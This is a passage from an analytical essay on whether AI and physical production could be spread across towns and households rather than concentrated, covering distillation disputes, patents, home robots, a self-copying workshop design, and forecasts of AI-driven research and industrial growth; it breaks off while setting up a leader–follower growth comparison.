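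In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because neither came out until later in 2025. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence, which the agencies haven't published.

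*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and threatened countermeasures. The practice is common. Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for early training data.

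By December, the US government had threatened more action against model distillation than it had taken. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would publicly list foreign companies that extract models and authorise sanctions against them, passed a House committee 43–0 in April. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation by mid-October.

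Technical defences and chip controls seem to have achieved more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing anonymous sources, reports that better safeguards against distillation helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A new American rule, in force since 19 November, also limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says that some operators already renting out such chips must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

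These defences may also harm honest customers, because the three agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to anyone they suspect of distillation. Konwinski objected to this kind of hidden control.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill but thinks it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of developers' terms of service. A developer could then expose foreign rivals to sanctions for more kinds of conduct by rewriting its own terms. If Congress created a property right in model outputs, the law would do much more to keep AI in few hands than it does now. Sokhansanj warns that such a right would let the leading developers learn from everyone else's writing while stopping others from learning from theirs.

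### What happened when the 3D-printing patent expired

Low-cost 3D printers are a popular example of what happens when a patent expires. In fused deposition, a nozzle melts plastic and builds an object in layers. Scott Crump, a co-founder of the printer company Stratasys, applied for a patent on the process in October 1989, and it expired in October 2009. Earlier that year Stratasys had launched its cheapest machine, the uPrint, at $14,900. By 2018 a home user could buy a Creality Ender 3 for about $200. The Ender 3 did less than the uPrint and needed more attention, but it was good enough for many people.

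The patent's expiry can't have been the only cause, because most of the fall in price from the uPrint happened while the patent was still in force, at least for people willing to assemble their own printer. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, had already published free plans for home-built printers that could make some of their own parts. MakerBot began shipping a $750 kit based on such work in April 2009, six months before the patent expired.

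Parts such as small controller boards and motors had also become cheap by then, and Chinese manufacturers later brought prices down further. The end of the patent probably helped most by making it safer to turn a hobby into a business, since a patent holder has more reason to sue a company with investors and a warehouse than a hobbyist. MakerBot raised $10 million in 2011, and Stratasys bought it two years later for about $400 million.

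Two other kinds of 3D printing help separate these causes. The core patent on stereolithography, which hardens liquid resin with light, expired in 2004, but no popular desktop machine appeared until 2012. Prices fell to a few hundred dollars only after manufacturers began using mass-produced display screens to shape the light. Important patents on laser sintering, which fuses powder, had expired by 2014. Ten years later, the machines still cost thousands of dollars because they need lasers, careful heating and safe ways to handle the powder.

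Stratasys also patented later improvements. Its patent on a heated chamber lasted until 2021, and makers of cheap printers mostly left that feature out. In 2024 Stratasys sued Bambu Lab, a successful Chinese manufacturer, over ten patents. A company can keep some control over the better machines long after it has lost control of the basic idea.

An expired patent helps if the parts are already cheap and people know how to put them together. This may be true of many robot parts, but it is not true of advanced chips. Patents that chipmakers applied for before December 2006 have expired, so anyone may use the inventions behind the chips of that time. Yet the chips Zeloof made in his garage only reached the feature size of 1971.

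### If AI can invent

AI could strengthen patents by letting its owner apply for them in bulk, though American law puts some limits on this. A US appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court took the same view in 2023 (Sharma, *Here's who owns what when it comes to AI*). Under the US patent office's November 2025 guidance, AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses it can be the inventor only if they conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and complete idea of how it would work. This guidance replaced a 2024 version whose test was whether the person had made a significant contribution.

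Someone who asks an AI for a better robot hand and gets back a finished design probably hasn't conceived it in the sense patent law requires of an inventor. But the patent office normally presumes that applicants have named the right inventors, so the requirement may matter only years later, when a competitor sued for infringement asks for the AI's records.

Patent fees would hardly deter a large company. At 2025 rates, getting an American patent and keeping it for its full term costs about $17,800 in official fees. Ten thousand patents would cost about $178 million in fees, plus legal work that AI might do cheaply. The fees would be under 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

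Suppose a small firm designs a robot with 1,000 features, and each has a 0.5% chance of infringing somebody's patent. The chance that none of them does is

0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%

On average the robot would infringe five patents. If each had a different owner, the royalties could add up to more than a single owner would charge for all five. The same could happen with separate owners of chips, data centres and models.

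But the small firm may have AI too. If it could find and redesign 99% of the infringing features before selling the robot, the average number of patents infringed would fall to 0.05, and the chance of infringing none would rise to about 95%. This assumes that nearly every patent can be designed around, which is often true for a hinge or a gripper but much less often for a drug molecule or a signal that every device must use to connect to a network.

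AI could also help the small firm stop others from getting patents. Nobody can validly patent something that is already public, so a charity could have an AI publish millions of possible robot designs. Courts might also start to rule that an invention is too obvious to patent if ordinary engineers with AI could easily reach it, though they haven't settled how AI changes that test.

The law allows people to rediscover trade secrets independently, and AI should make this easier. An AI that can run its own experiments on software might find a rival's training method within weeks if it has enough chips. Rediscovering a chipmaker's recipe would still require a fab and months of trial wafers. Easier invention probably weakens legal control over software and simple machines but leaves the owners of expensive laboratories and factories with most of their current advantage.

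### Other countries, private homes and the state

A patent applies only in the countries that grant it. If an American robot company hasn't applied for one in our country of five million people, a workshop there can build the robot for local customers. The company could still block the workshop's exports to the United States. Even a court victory can be worth little abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment for theft of trade secrets against XTAL, a company that former ASML employees had set up in California. XTAL filed for bankruptcy, and according to Reuters the engineer behind it kept working in Beijing with government support.

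Patents are even harder to enforce against households. Britain and much of Europe exempt private, non-commercial use of a patented invention. American law has no such general exemption, but a patent lawsuit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a company would rarely know what someone had built in their garage. The company would do better to sue the website that hosts the designs or the firm that sells the kits. People who can make a machine from generic parts are therefore safer than people who need a special component from a company the patent owner can sue.

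Governments can override patents. The US government may use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only claim compensation. International trade rules let other countries license a patent without the owner's consent, subject to conditions. A small state that urgently needed farm robots could therefore legally make a patented design. But overriding patents would not give it a chip recipe that TSMC had never written down, or a scanner that ASML had not built.

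States can also keep know-how at home even if its owner wants to share it. In October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need licences. Chinese companies already have to register before they sell or license any of the 40 abroad.

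The draft is unclear about what counts as exporting an AI model. If the Chinese government decided that publishing a model's weights counts as exporting it, it could cut off towns in other countries from the best models they can now download, even if the developers were willing to give them away.

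## Whether robots and their manufacture can be scaled down to the home

A town with its own chips and its own copy of a model would still need robots for physical work such as picking crops and lifting patients. People who expect robots to be widely distributed may mean that households will own capable robots, that households or towns will make their own, or that they will do so without outside suppliers. Households can already buy robots, though not yet very capable ones. There is much less evidence that they could make robots, and almost none that they could do so without outside suppliers.

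### What a household can buy

| Machine | Price | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, an open-source arm | about $120 in parts (2025) | Pick up, stack and sort small objects on a table |
| Unitree R1, a small humanoid | from $5,900 (2025) | Walk and do stunts; the buyer has to program anything useful |
| 1X NEO, a home humanoid | $20,000, or $499 a month | Basic chores alone, others with a person steering it |
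| Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid | about $300,000 in one large order | Carry containers in warehouses |

The robot NEO, which is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, comes closest to a household servant. Its American maker, 1X, planned to start deliveries in the United States in 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A subscriber's payments would add up to the full purchase price after three years and four months.

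SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, describes an early press test in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered 1X's robot NEO the whole time. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. For the first owners, the robot can do only simple jobs alone, and 1X has blocked it from cooking. For an unfamiliar job, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees the home through the robot's cameras and guides its arms. Owners can also steer it themselves.

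NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they grip. Vargas (2026, *Home robots can already walk*) thinks the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

In September 2026, 1X's competitor Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own tests, but it counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, and the improvement is large. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* also describes a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but we can't tell from that demonstration how often the robot would fail if it did the job every day.

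At Figure's rate, a robot given ten household jobs a day would fail at four or five of them. At a 99% success rate it would fail once every ten days, which might be acceptable for handling towels but not for lifting an elderly parent out of the bath.

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the same part arrives in the same place each time. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Even so, few humanoids do useful work anywhere. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He thinks only a few thousand are working and most of the others are for entertainment. Agility, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, sold no robots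 and took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, with five million in use and more than 600,000 installed in 2025. But Epoch AI left most of them out of its review of autonomous robots, because they follow a script or a person controls them.

A firm can also afford a much more expensive robot than a household can, because it can use the robot for more hours each day. A related company has ordered 1,000 robots from Agility for $300 million, or $300,000 each. If one works sixteen hours a day for five years, it costs about $10 an hour before power and repairs. A $20,000 robot that works one hour a day at home for five years costs about $11 an hour. Neighbours could share a robot to lower the cost, but they would have to move it between houses, and many would want it at the same time, around dinner.

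### Cheap arms and downloadable controllers

Hobbyists can build a robot arm, such as the SO-101, for far less than any of these companies charge for a robot. Its plastic parts are 3D-printed, and six small motors, at about $14 each, make up most of the cost. It can lift only a few hundred grams and is bolted or clamped to a table, so it is mainly useful for learning and research.

The software that controls such an arm is often free too. SmolVLA, an open-weight model that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, has 450 million parameters and runs on an ordinary home computer. It turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In Hugging Face's own tests on a nearly identical arm, its average score was about 78% on three table-top jobs after training on a few dozen demonstrations of each. The testers gave half marks for half-finished attempts, so the share of attempts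 it completed was lower than that.

Larger open-weight models can control more capable machines. Nvidia has published several for humanoids, and anyone can download π0.5, which has controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Its developers collected about 400 hours of recordings with mobile robots in real homes and added data from other robots and from the web. A town could adapt a model like this to its own clinic, but it would need a robot whose maker lets owners change the software. A family that buys a NEO owns the robot but depends on 1X for most of what it learns to do.

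### Motors, gears and magnets

Much of the cost of a humanoid is in its actuators, the units that move its joints. Each contains a motor, a set of gears, sensors and control electronics. The motor spins fast but with little turning force, so the gears reduce its speed to increase the force. Many robot joints use strain-wave gears, in which a thin metal ring flexes as it turns inside a stiffer one. These gears are compact and have almost no play, but they need very accurate machining. Harmonic Drive Systems in Japan and Leaderdrive in China are two leading suppliers.

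Of all a robot's parts, the magnets in its motors have the most concentrated supply. Strong, light magnets contain rare-earth metals, and China made about 94% of these magnets in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. When China began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, Elon Musk said the requirement had affected production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. The same year, Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

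A country that bought its chips from American firms and its robots from Chinese ones would depend on two rival governments, either of which could cut off an essential supply. Magnets are easier to replace than chips, though. Motors can run on electromagnets alone if the designer accepts more weight, which matters a lot in a walking robot's arm but very little in a lathe. An engineer commenting on the Autofac, a design for a self-copying workshop, suggested driving robots and machine tools with high-pressure oil from one shared pump. Each joint would then need only a small control motor, and the robot far fewer expensive electronics.

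### From home printers to robots that assemble robots

A household that wanted to make robots could start by printing parts and assembling them with bought motors. The RepRap project has already made 3D printers this way. In 2008 a RepRap in Bath printed all the plastic parts for a second one, which started printing parts for a third soon after someone assembled it. People still had to buy the motors, rods and electronics. In *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a mechanical engineer says assembling a RepRap takes more than nine hours of careful work.

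He proposes removing that labour with a robot arm that orders parts online and assembles another arm. He says that arms priced from $200 to $40,000 sell for about twice the cost of their components, so having arms assemble each other could at most halve the price. He also hopes that everyone who bought one would own "a bit of the means of production".

A commenter replied that it wouldn't work, for the same reason that 3D printers haven't replaced factories for cheap plastic goods. A factory making millions of copies can afford specialised machines that make each one very cheaply. The engineer partly agreed, but thought self-copying robots would be cheaper where people want only a few of something, where demand changes suddenly, or where shipping is very expensive, as on Mars.

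The later history of 3D printing mostly supports the commenter. Few people got a printer made on a neighbour's printer, because a factory-made one soon cost $200. Prusa Research, a Czech company, does use printers to make parts for new printers on a commercial scale, but it owns the hundreds of machines that do this.

### The Autofac, step by step

*It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for making machines at home scale. Carl Feynman, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers and robots, calls his machine the Autofac. It would be a metal shed about a metre in each direction, weighing 50 kilograms, with a small two-armed robot inside. The robot would use a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and tools for rolling sheet, drawing wire, winding motors and making ball bearings.

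The owner would supply it with 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It would build a second shed against its own, fill the shed with machines and finish a working copy after about a month, leaving a can of scrap and used oil. Between copies, it would make parts to order for money.

Feynman estimates how long a copy takes by starting with a full-size machine shop. He takes the price of all its machines, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats everything left as wages. This comes to about one year of a machinist's work, and a professional machinist he asked gave a similar answer. He then adjusts the year three times:

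1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

The factor of 1/5 is for size. In a machine one-fifth as long, a tool moving at the same speed has one-fifth as far to travel, so it finishes each cut in a fifth of the time. The factor of 1/4 is for working day and night, since a week has 168 hours and a machinist works about 40 of them. The factor of 2 allows for the robot being clumsier than a person. If the robot took ten times as long as a person instead of twice as long, a copy would take six months.

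The machine would draw 3 kilowatts continuously and use about 2,600 kilowatt-hours per copy, which would cost around $400 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An Autofac could make only small parts at first, but it could build a larger Autofac, which could build a larger one still.

AI is the newest part of the plan. A model that understands images and text would control the arms, while ordinary software handled arithmetic, planning and the paths of the cutting tools. When an Autofac got stuck, it would ask a person, and the answer would go to all the others. As the number of machines grew, each would have to ask for help less often, or people couldn't keep up. Feynman says he can only hope that the machines will need less help over time.

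People tend to laugh at the idea of a small factory that copies itself, according to Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, an essay about an idea of Carl's father, the physicist Richard Feynman. In everyday experience, a factory is much bigger than its products. But simple machine tools have copied themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that Doug Goncz apparently sold one for $300 in 1997. Copying in this loose sense is easy if people do the rest of the work.

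### What machinists and engineers objected to

Feynman answered many objections underneath his post, including one critic's claim that he had forgotten how quickly tools wear out. Modern workshops cut steel with carbide, which an Autofac couldn't make. Feynman would use hardened steel instead, as workshops did a century ago. The machine could soften a worn tool, cut a new edge and harden it again. The critic replied that such steel needs uncommon metals of its own, and that specialists had given it up for most jobs because carbide saves money.

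Others doubted that a handful of alloys would be enough. Feynman thought about six would do, since machinists often make good parts from unidentified scrap. His critic agreed that other alloys might work but said that the wrong one could cost several times as much to buy or cut.

Another reader asked whether precision would decline with each copy, as it does in photocopies of photocopies. Feynman answered that engineers worked out how to make accurate tools from less accurate ones between 1750 and 1840. They did it partly by rubbing surfaces together with abrasive powder, which Feynman then added to his list of supplies. This answer is convincing because somebody must have made the first accurate machine tools with less accurate ones.

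A company had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining, and a former employee described what people still did there. They changed cutting edges once or twice a shift and then spent up to an hour adjusting the machine. They cleared away tangled metal shavings, sometimes every fifteen minutes. If someone measured a part that wasn't quite clean, the machine adjusted itself wrongly and ruined the next one or two. Feynman thought a pair of robot arms could do all of this, and that programmers could fix each software fault for all Autofacs at once.

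The former employee also thought partial automation was well worth it, since the company made a lot of money from it. But he estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would need 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. A system that also made its own electronics, plastics and lubricants would need far more. Nobody has built an Autofac, and Feynman himself expects that building one will take many years.

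His replies make a better case that an Autofac could work than that a household should want one. He accepts inefficiency as long as the machine's products are worth more than its supplies, because his priority is to make copies quickly. That might suit someone who wants to build industry in the Arctic, his own example. But a household that needs one new robot every ten years gains nothing from quick copying and would probably find a mass-produced robot cheaper.

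For instance, the core of an electric motor is a stack of thin steel plates. A specialised plant stamps them out of sheet steel by the thousand. A workshop that cut each plate on a milling machine would take far longer and waste most of the steel. Feynman agreed that milling the plates would be madness and would roll thin sheet instead, but the workshop would still have to cut the sheet to shape.

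Another commenter suggested a single system a thousand times as large, with room for more alloys, better tools and a lubricant plant. Feynman prefers small machines because they copy themselves sooner; a full-size shop would take 25 weeks by his method. If the commenter is right, only a large firm or a state could afford the best self-copying factory. Feynman also concedes that humanoids working in existing factories may succeed before his design, and firms already own those factories.

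### When 98 per cent isn't enough

A self-copying system's replication closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. Engineers can measure this share by mass, value or number of parts, and the results can be very different. Freitas and Merkle call the parts the system must get from outside "vitamins", because people also need small amounts of substances their bodies can't make.

By weight, Feynman's supplies are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels and all the electronics. He got these shares by scaling down from the American economy. One reader objected that the United States imports much of its electronics from Taiwan and China.

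A 60-kilogram load would contain about 55 kilograms of steel, 3.6 of lubricant and 1.2 of everything else. If the steel cost $2 a kilogram, the lubricant $5 a kilogram and the remaining parts $2,000 altogether, those parts would make up 2% of the weight and 94% of the cost. A commenter similarly said that Feynman should count value or labour instead of kilograms.

Even value understates how much the parts matter. If the owner has a stock S of each input and one copy needs an amount r of it, the number of copies the owner can make is

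min(S₁/r₁, S₂/r₂, S₃/r₃, …)

The scarcest input limits how many Autofacs a town could make. With ten tonnes of steel but only three sets of electronics, it could make three and have more than nine tonnes of steel left over.

Feynman's design also runs most of its AI in a remote data centre. If the data centre's owner ended the service, every Autofac in the town would stop at once, even those built entirely from local parts. The town could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own chips, if a good enough model were available.

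The imported parts are at least light enough to stockpile easily. A thousand sets would weigh little more than a tonne, so a town could keep years of supplies in a garage. Some readers suggested replacing these parts with much cruder electronics. Small-scale fabs could probably make chips that control a motor, but not chips that run the AI. Making even 1980s-quality chips takes dozens of very pure chemicals.

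Steel production isn't entirely local either. Feynman guesses that a mill should melt at least about a cubic metre at a time, because a smaller batch loses heat too quickly. By his figures, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs with a load each month. A town of 20,000 people has perhaps 8,000 households, so it couldn't use all the mill's output even if every household had an Autofac.

A 1980 NASA summer study went much further. Its designers imagined landing about 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon to mine the soil and build a complete second factory in a year. Freitas and Merkle describe the planned workshops, where a casting robot would make moulds, furnaces would melt metal and rock, and lasers would finish the parts. The plan included an electronics plant, although the designers accepted that sending chips from Earth might be more practical.

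| Design | What goes in | What it makes | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepRap | Plastic filament | Its own plastic parts | Motors, rods, electronics and a person to assemble it |
| Autofac | Steel castings, rods and plates | Most of its metal parts, and the assembled copy | Electronics, lubricant, small supplies and a data centre |
| NASA's lunar factory | Lunar soil and sunlight | Metal, rock and some electronic parts | Probably chips |

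Designs that do more of the work themselves are larger. RepRap fits on a desk, while the lunar factory would weigh as much as 2,000 Autofacs.

A machine that makes fewer of its own parts can be small, but its ability to copy itself may then be worth very little. Freitas and Merkle give the extreme case of a robot that copies itself from robots that are already 99.99% complete. It could count as self-copying just by adding the last part, but its owner would have to buy nearly finished robots. Copying is most valuable when the inputs are cheap, but cheap inputs such as ore and scrap need the most processing.

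### Could the whole chain run without people?

Nobody has a serious plan for a household that makes its own chips, magnets and steel. The closest forecasts are for a much larger system. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could be self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as AI controlling enough mines, fabs, power plants and robots to keep growing even if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

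They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks robots are limited mostly by their AI rather than their bodies. If she is right, better software could make the thousands of humanoids that companies already build each year useful, and growth in production would become fairly predictable. She also expects companies to train AI on the unwritten skills of workers in chip factories, because making more chips would be so profitable.

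Lee thinks that robot hands are still far worse than human ones and, above all, that robots break too often. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth having, however clever it is. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots that worked well and thought they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, although the company has grown a great deal. Once a humanoid works as well as a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to reach the hundreds of millions that would be needed. He also thinks restarting the world's fabs could take decades if everyone who knew how to run them disappeared.

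Figure's jump from 9% to 56% came from better training data, which fits Cotra's view. Zhou estimates that most humanoids aren't working, which fits Lee's view and means production figures alone may be misleading. Neither is much evidence about repairs, which Lee considers essential. Companies rarely publish how long their robots last, so his doubts are hard to dismiss.

Cotra and Lee agree that AI would need far fewer people before it needed none. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as repairing a cable in a crawl space or freeing a jammed machine in a Chilean mine. These workers would be spread across the world.

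If Cotra is right, a household will probably be able to buy a very good robot but won't become self-sufficient. Her forecast is about the whole supply chain, which wouldn't fit into a town. A company or state that controlled such a chain could run it without workers, so strikes would no longer threaten it, which is what Hadshar fears. Other owners could still bargain with it if they held parts of the chain that it couldn't replace. Cotra also mentions a different route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines, partly biological. These might be small enough for a home, but whoever invented them would have them first.

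If Lee is right, people will keep some of their bargaining power for decades, because firms will still need them for the last few per cent of the work. But firms will also cope with unreliable robots more easily than households will. If each robot needs an hour of a technician's time a week, one technician can look after about 35 of them in a warehouse. A household with one robot would have to wait for a visit or learn to repair it. A town could employ its own technician and keep spare parts. If it had 100 robots and each needed one new actuator a year, 500 spare actuators would last through a five-year embargo.

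## Whether fast growth turns a small lead into lasting dominance

Even if a town gets through a five-year embargo on spare parts, the country that imposed it may have grown much stronger in the meantime. That country's economy will be about 16% larger if it grows by 3% a year, and 32 times as large if it doubles every year. A lead of a few months hardly matters at 3% growth, but it could decide a conflict when economies double every year.

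### Three ways growth could feed on itself

The fastest kind of feedback, the one behind an intelligence explosion, involves only software. Better methods let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers. AI could also design better chips, but this is slower because a foundry has to make each design. Or AI and robots could expand the whole supply chain, including fabs, mines and power stations.

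| Feedback through | What slows each round | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs, which take up to months | Developers with leading models and a great many chips |
| Chip design | Months of manufacturing | Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei, if a foundry has room for their orders |
| The whole chain | Building fabs and power stations, which takes years | Large industrial countries, alliances and perhaps a very rich company |

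A town with fifty chips could use what comes out of any of these loops, but its own contribution would be tiny.

Software feedback can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose each improvement doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, and twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, so the waits might be 12 months, then 9, then under 7. If each takes three times as much work, the waits are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing.

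The dividing line in this example is a doubling of the work each time. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research don't settle which side of the line we are on, but there is a good chance that progress would accelerate. Tom Davidson, of the Oxford research institute Forethought, estimated in March 2025 that the feedback would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and could produce as many as ten. At triple the speed, the four-month lag of open-weight models would equal a year of progress at the old speed, unless followers sped up too.

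Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the intelligence explosion is not a very useful concept. He compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but a lot else had to change before economies grew faster.

### What the AI companies have measured

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting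 four to eight hours needed human intervention.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough for an intelligence explosion.

Both sets of findings can be right, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up still limit the pace of the whole project. If programming takes 40% of the time and AI makes it instantaneous, the pace rises by only two-thirds. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. Even a doubling of the pace would not be an explosion unless it led to further doublings.

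The sceptical findings are the better guide to where things stood in September because they address speed directly, but they may soon be out of date. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, even if one discounts the figure because Anthropic's own models did the rating.

### From better-directed workers to robots that build robots

Copying a factory doesn't require a new discovery, so industry could keep growing even if research slowed. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

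Hadshar and Davidson, who analysed this industrial explosion in 2025, expect it to begin with human labour. AI could direct manual workers well enough to bring most of them close to the productivity of the best, which might double output per worker. Better-run firms might triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs might roughly double the manual workforce. Together these gains would raise physical output to about ten times today's level.

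The last gain is the least certain. One commenter pointed out that most of the world's workers already do manual work, and thought many office workers would rather live on benefits than join them. The tenfold rise would also happen only once, because nobody can manufacture more people.

Robots can be manufactured, and Hadshar and Davidson estimate in two ways how quickly their number could double. First, American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so investing all of it in more buildings and machines would double the stock in about two years. Clever AI management might cut this to a year or less. Second, they estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A simple calculation gives five months, which they lengthen to one or two years, then shorten to about one year because AI would make the robots cheaper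 to build.

They also expect doublings to get faster as manufacturers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. The difference between one and five matters a great deal.

### Energy, metals and chips

A robot may pay for itself quickly while the mines and steel mills behind it take much longer to expand. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tests the one-year estimate against the whole supply chain. He uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs, robots costing $30,000 each, and computers to control them. Then he calculates g, the fastest yearly rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested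 everything it made. The doubling time is

ln 2 / g

Binder calculates a growth rate, g, of 0.59 a year if factories run at the capacity they could reach in an emergency, which would double output every 1.2 years. If they run nonstop, g is 0.95 and output would double every nine months. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling times would be about 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively. These figures allow for construction delays and poorer ores, but not for new technology beyond what automation requires. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time if manufacturers adapt their methods to robots.

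But an economy would have to reorganise before it could grow at these rates. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Other countries would therefore have some time to react.

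The whole calculation depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. A commenter on Forethought's podcast with Binder said his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That would make them a reply to economists who think such fast growth is physically impossible, but not to those who doubt that full automation is coming.

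One of the main objections to fast growth is that a factory running on solar panels can't copy itself faster than the panels can generate the energy needed to make more panels. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* puts this payback time at about 1.6 years for an economy powered by today's large solar farms. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, or 0.64 a year, so output could double every 13 months at best. The needs of other industries lengthen the doubling time to about 17 months. Binder thinks much thinner panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could cut the payback time to about ten days. His design relies on cells that nobody has yet deployed at scale, so it is more relevant to later doublings than to the first few.

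Raw materials look like less of a problem. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but other energy sources exist. In an economy ten times as large, Binder expects miners to use ore containing about 0.15% copper, down from 0.5% today, which would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Mining is only about 1% of output, so this would barely slow growth, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

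Chips are a more serious worry. One commenter on Binder's work expected advanced chip production to be the main limit on annual doublings. ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners in 2025, and doubling that every year would mean shipping more than 1,500 in 2030. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that extra spending can make up for long lead times. But he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and he acknowledged that his tables might hide the problem by including chips in a larger industry. A part that makes up a small share of the cost can still limit growth if nothing can replace it, as with the Autofac's electronics.

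Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. Lee's forecast that robots will do 95 to 99% of many jobs would therefore still allow a lot of growth. But workers may not be able to move fast enough, because retraining an accountant to repair chip-making tools takes years, and production that doubles every year grows twentyfold in just over four years.

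### A follower one year behind

Suppose a leader and a follower grow along the same path, with the follower starting a year later. If output doubles every year, the leader's output is always twice the follower's.

Now suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is within Hadshar and Davidson's range. The leader's first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. Both countries start with an output of 1. The last column shows what happens if the follower can copy each of the leader's speed-ups three months later, instead of having to reach the same size first.

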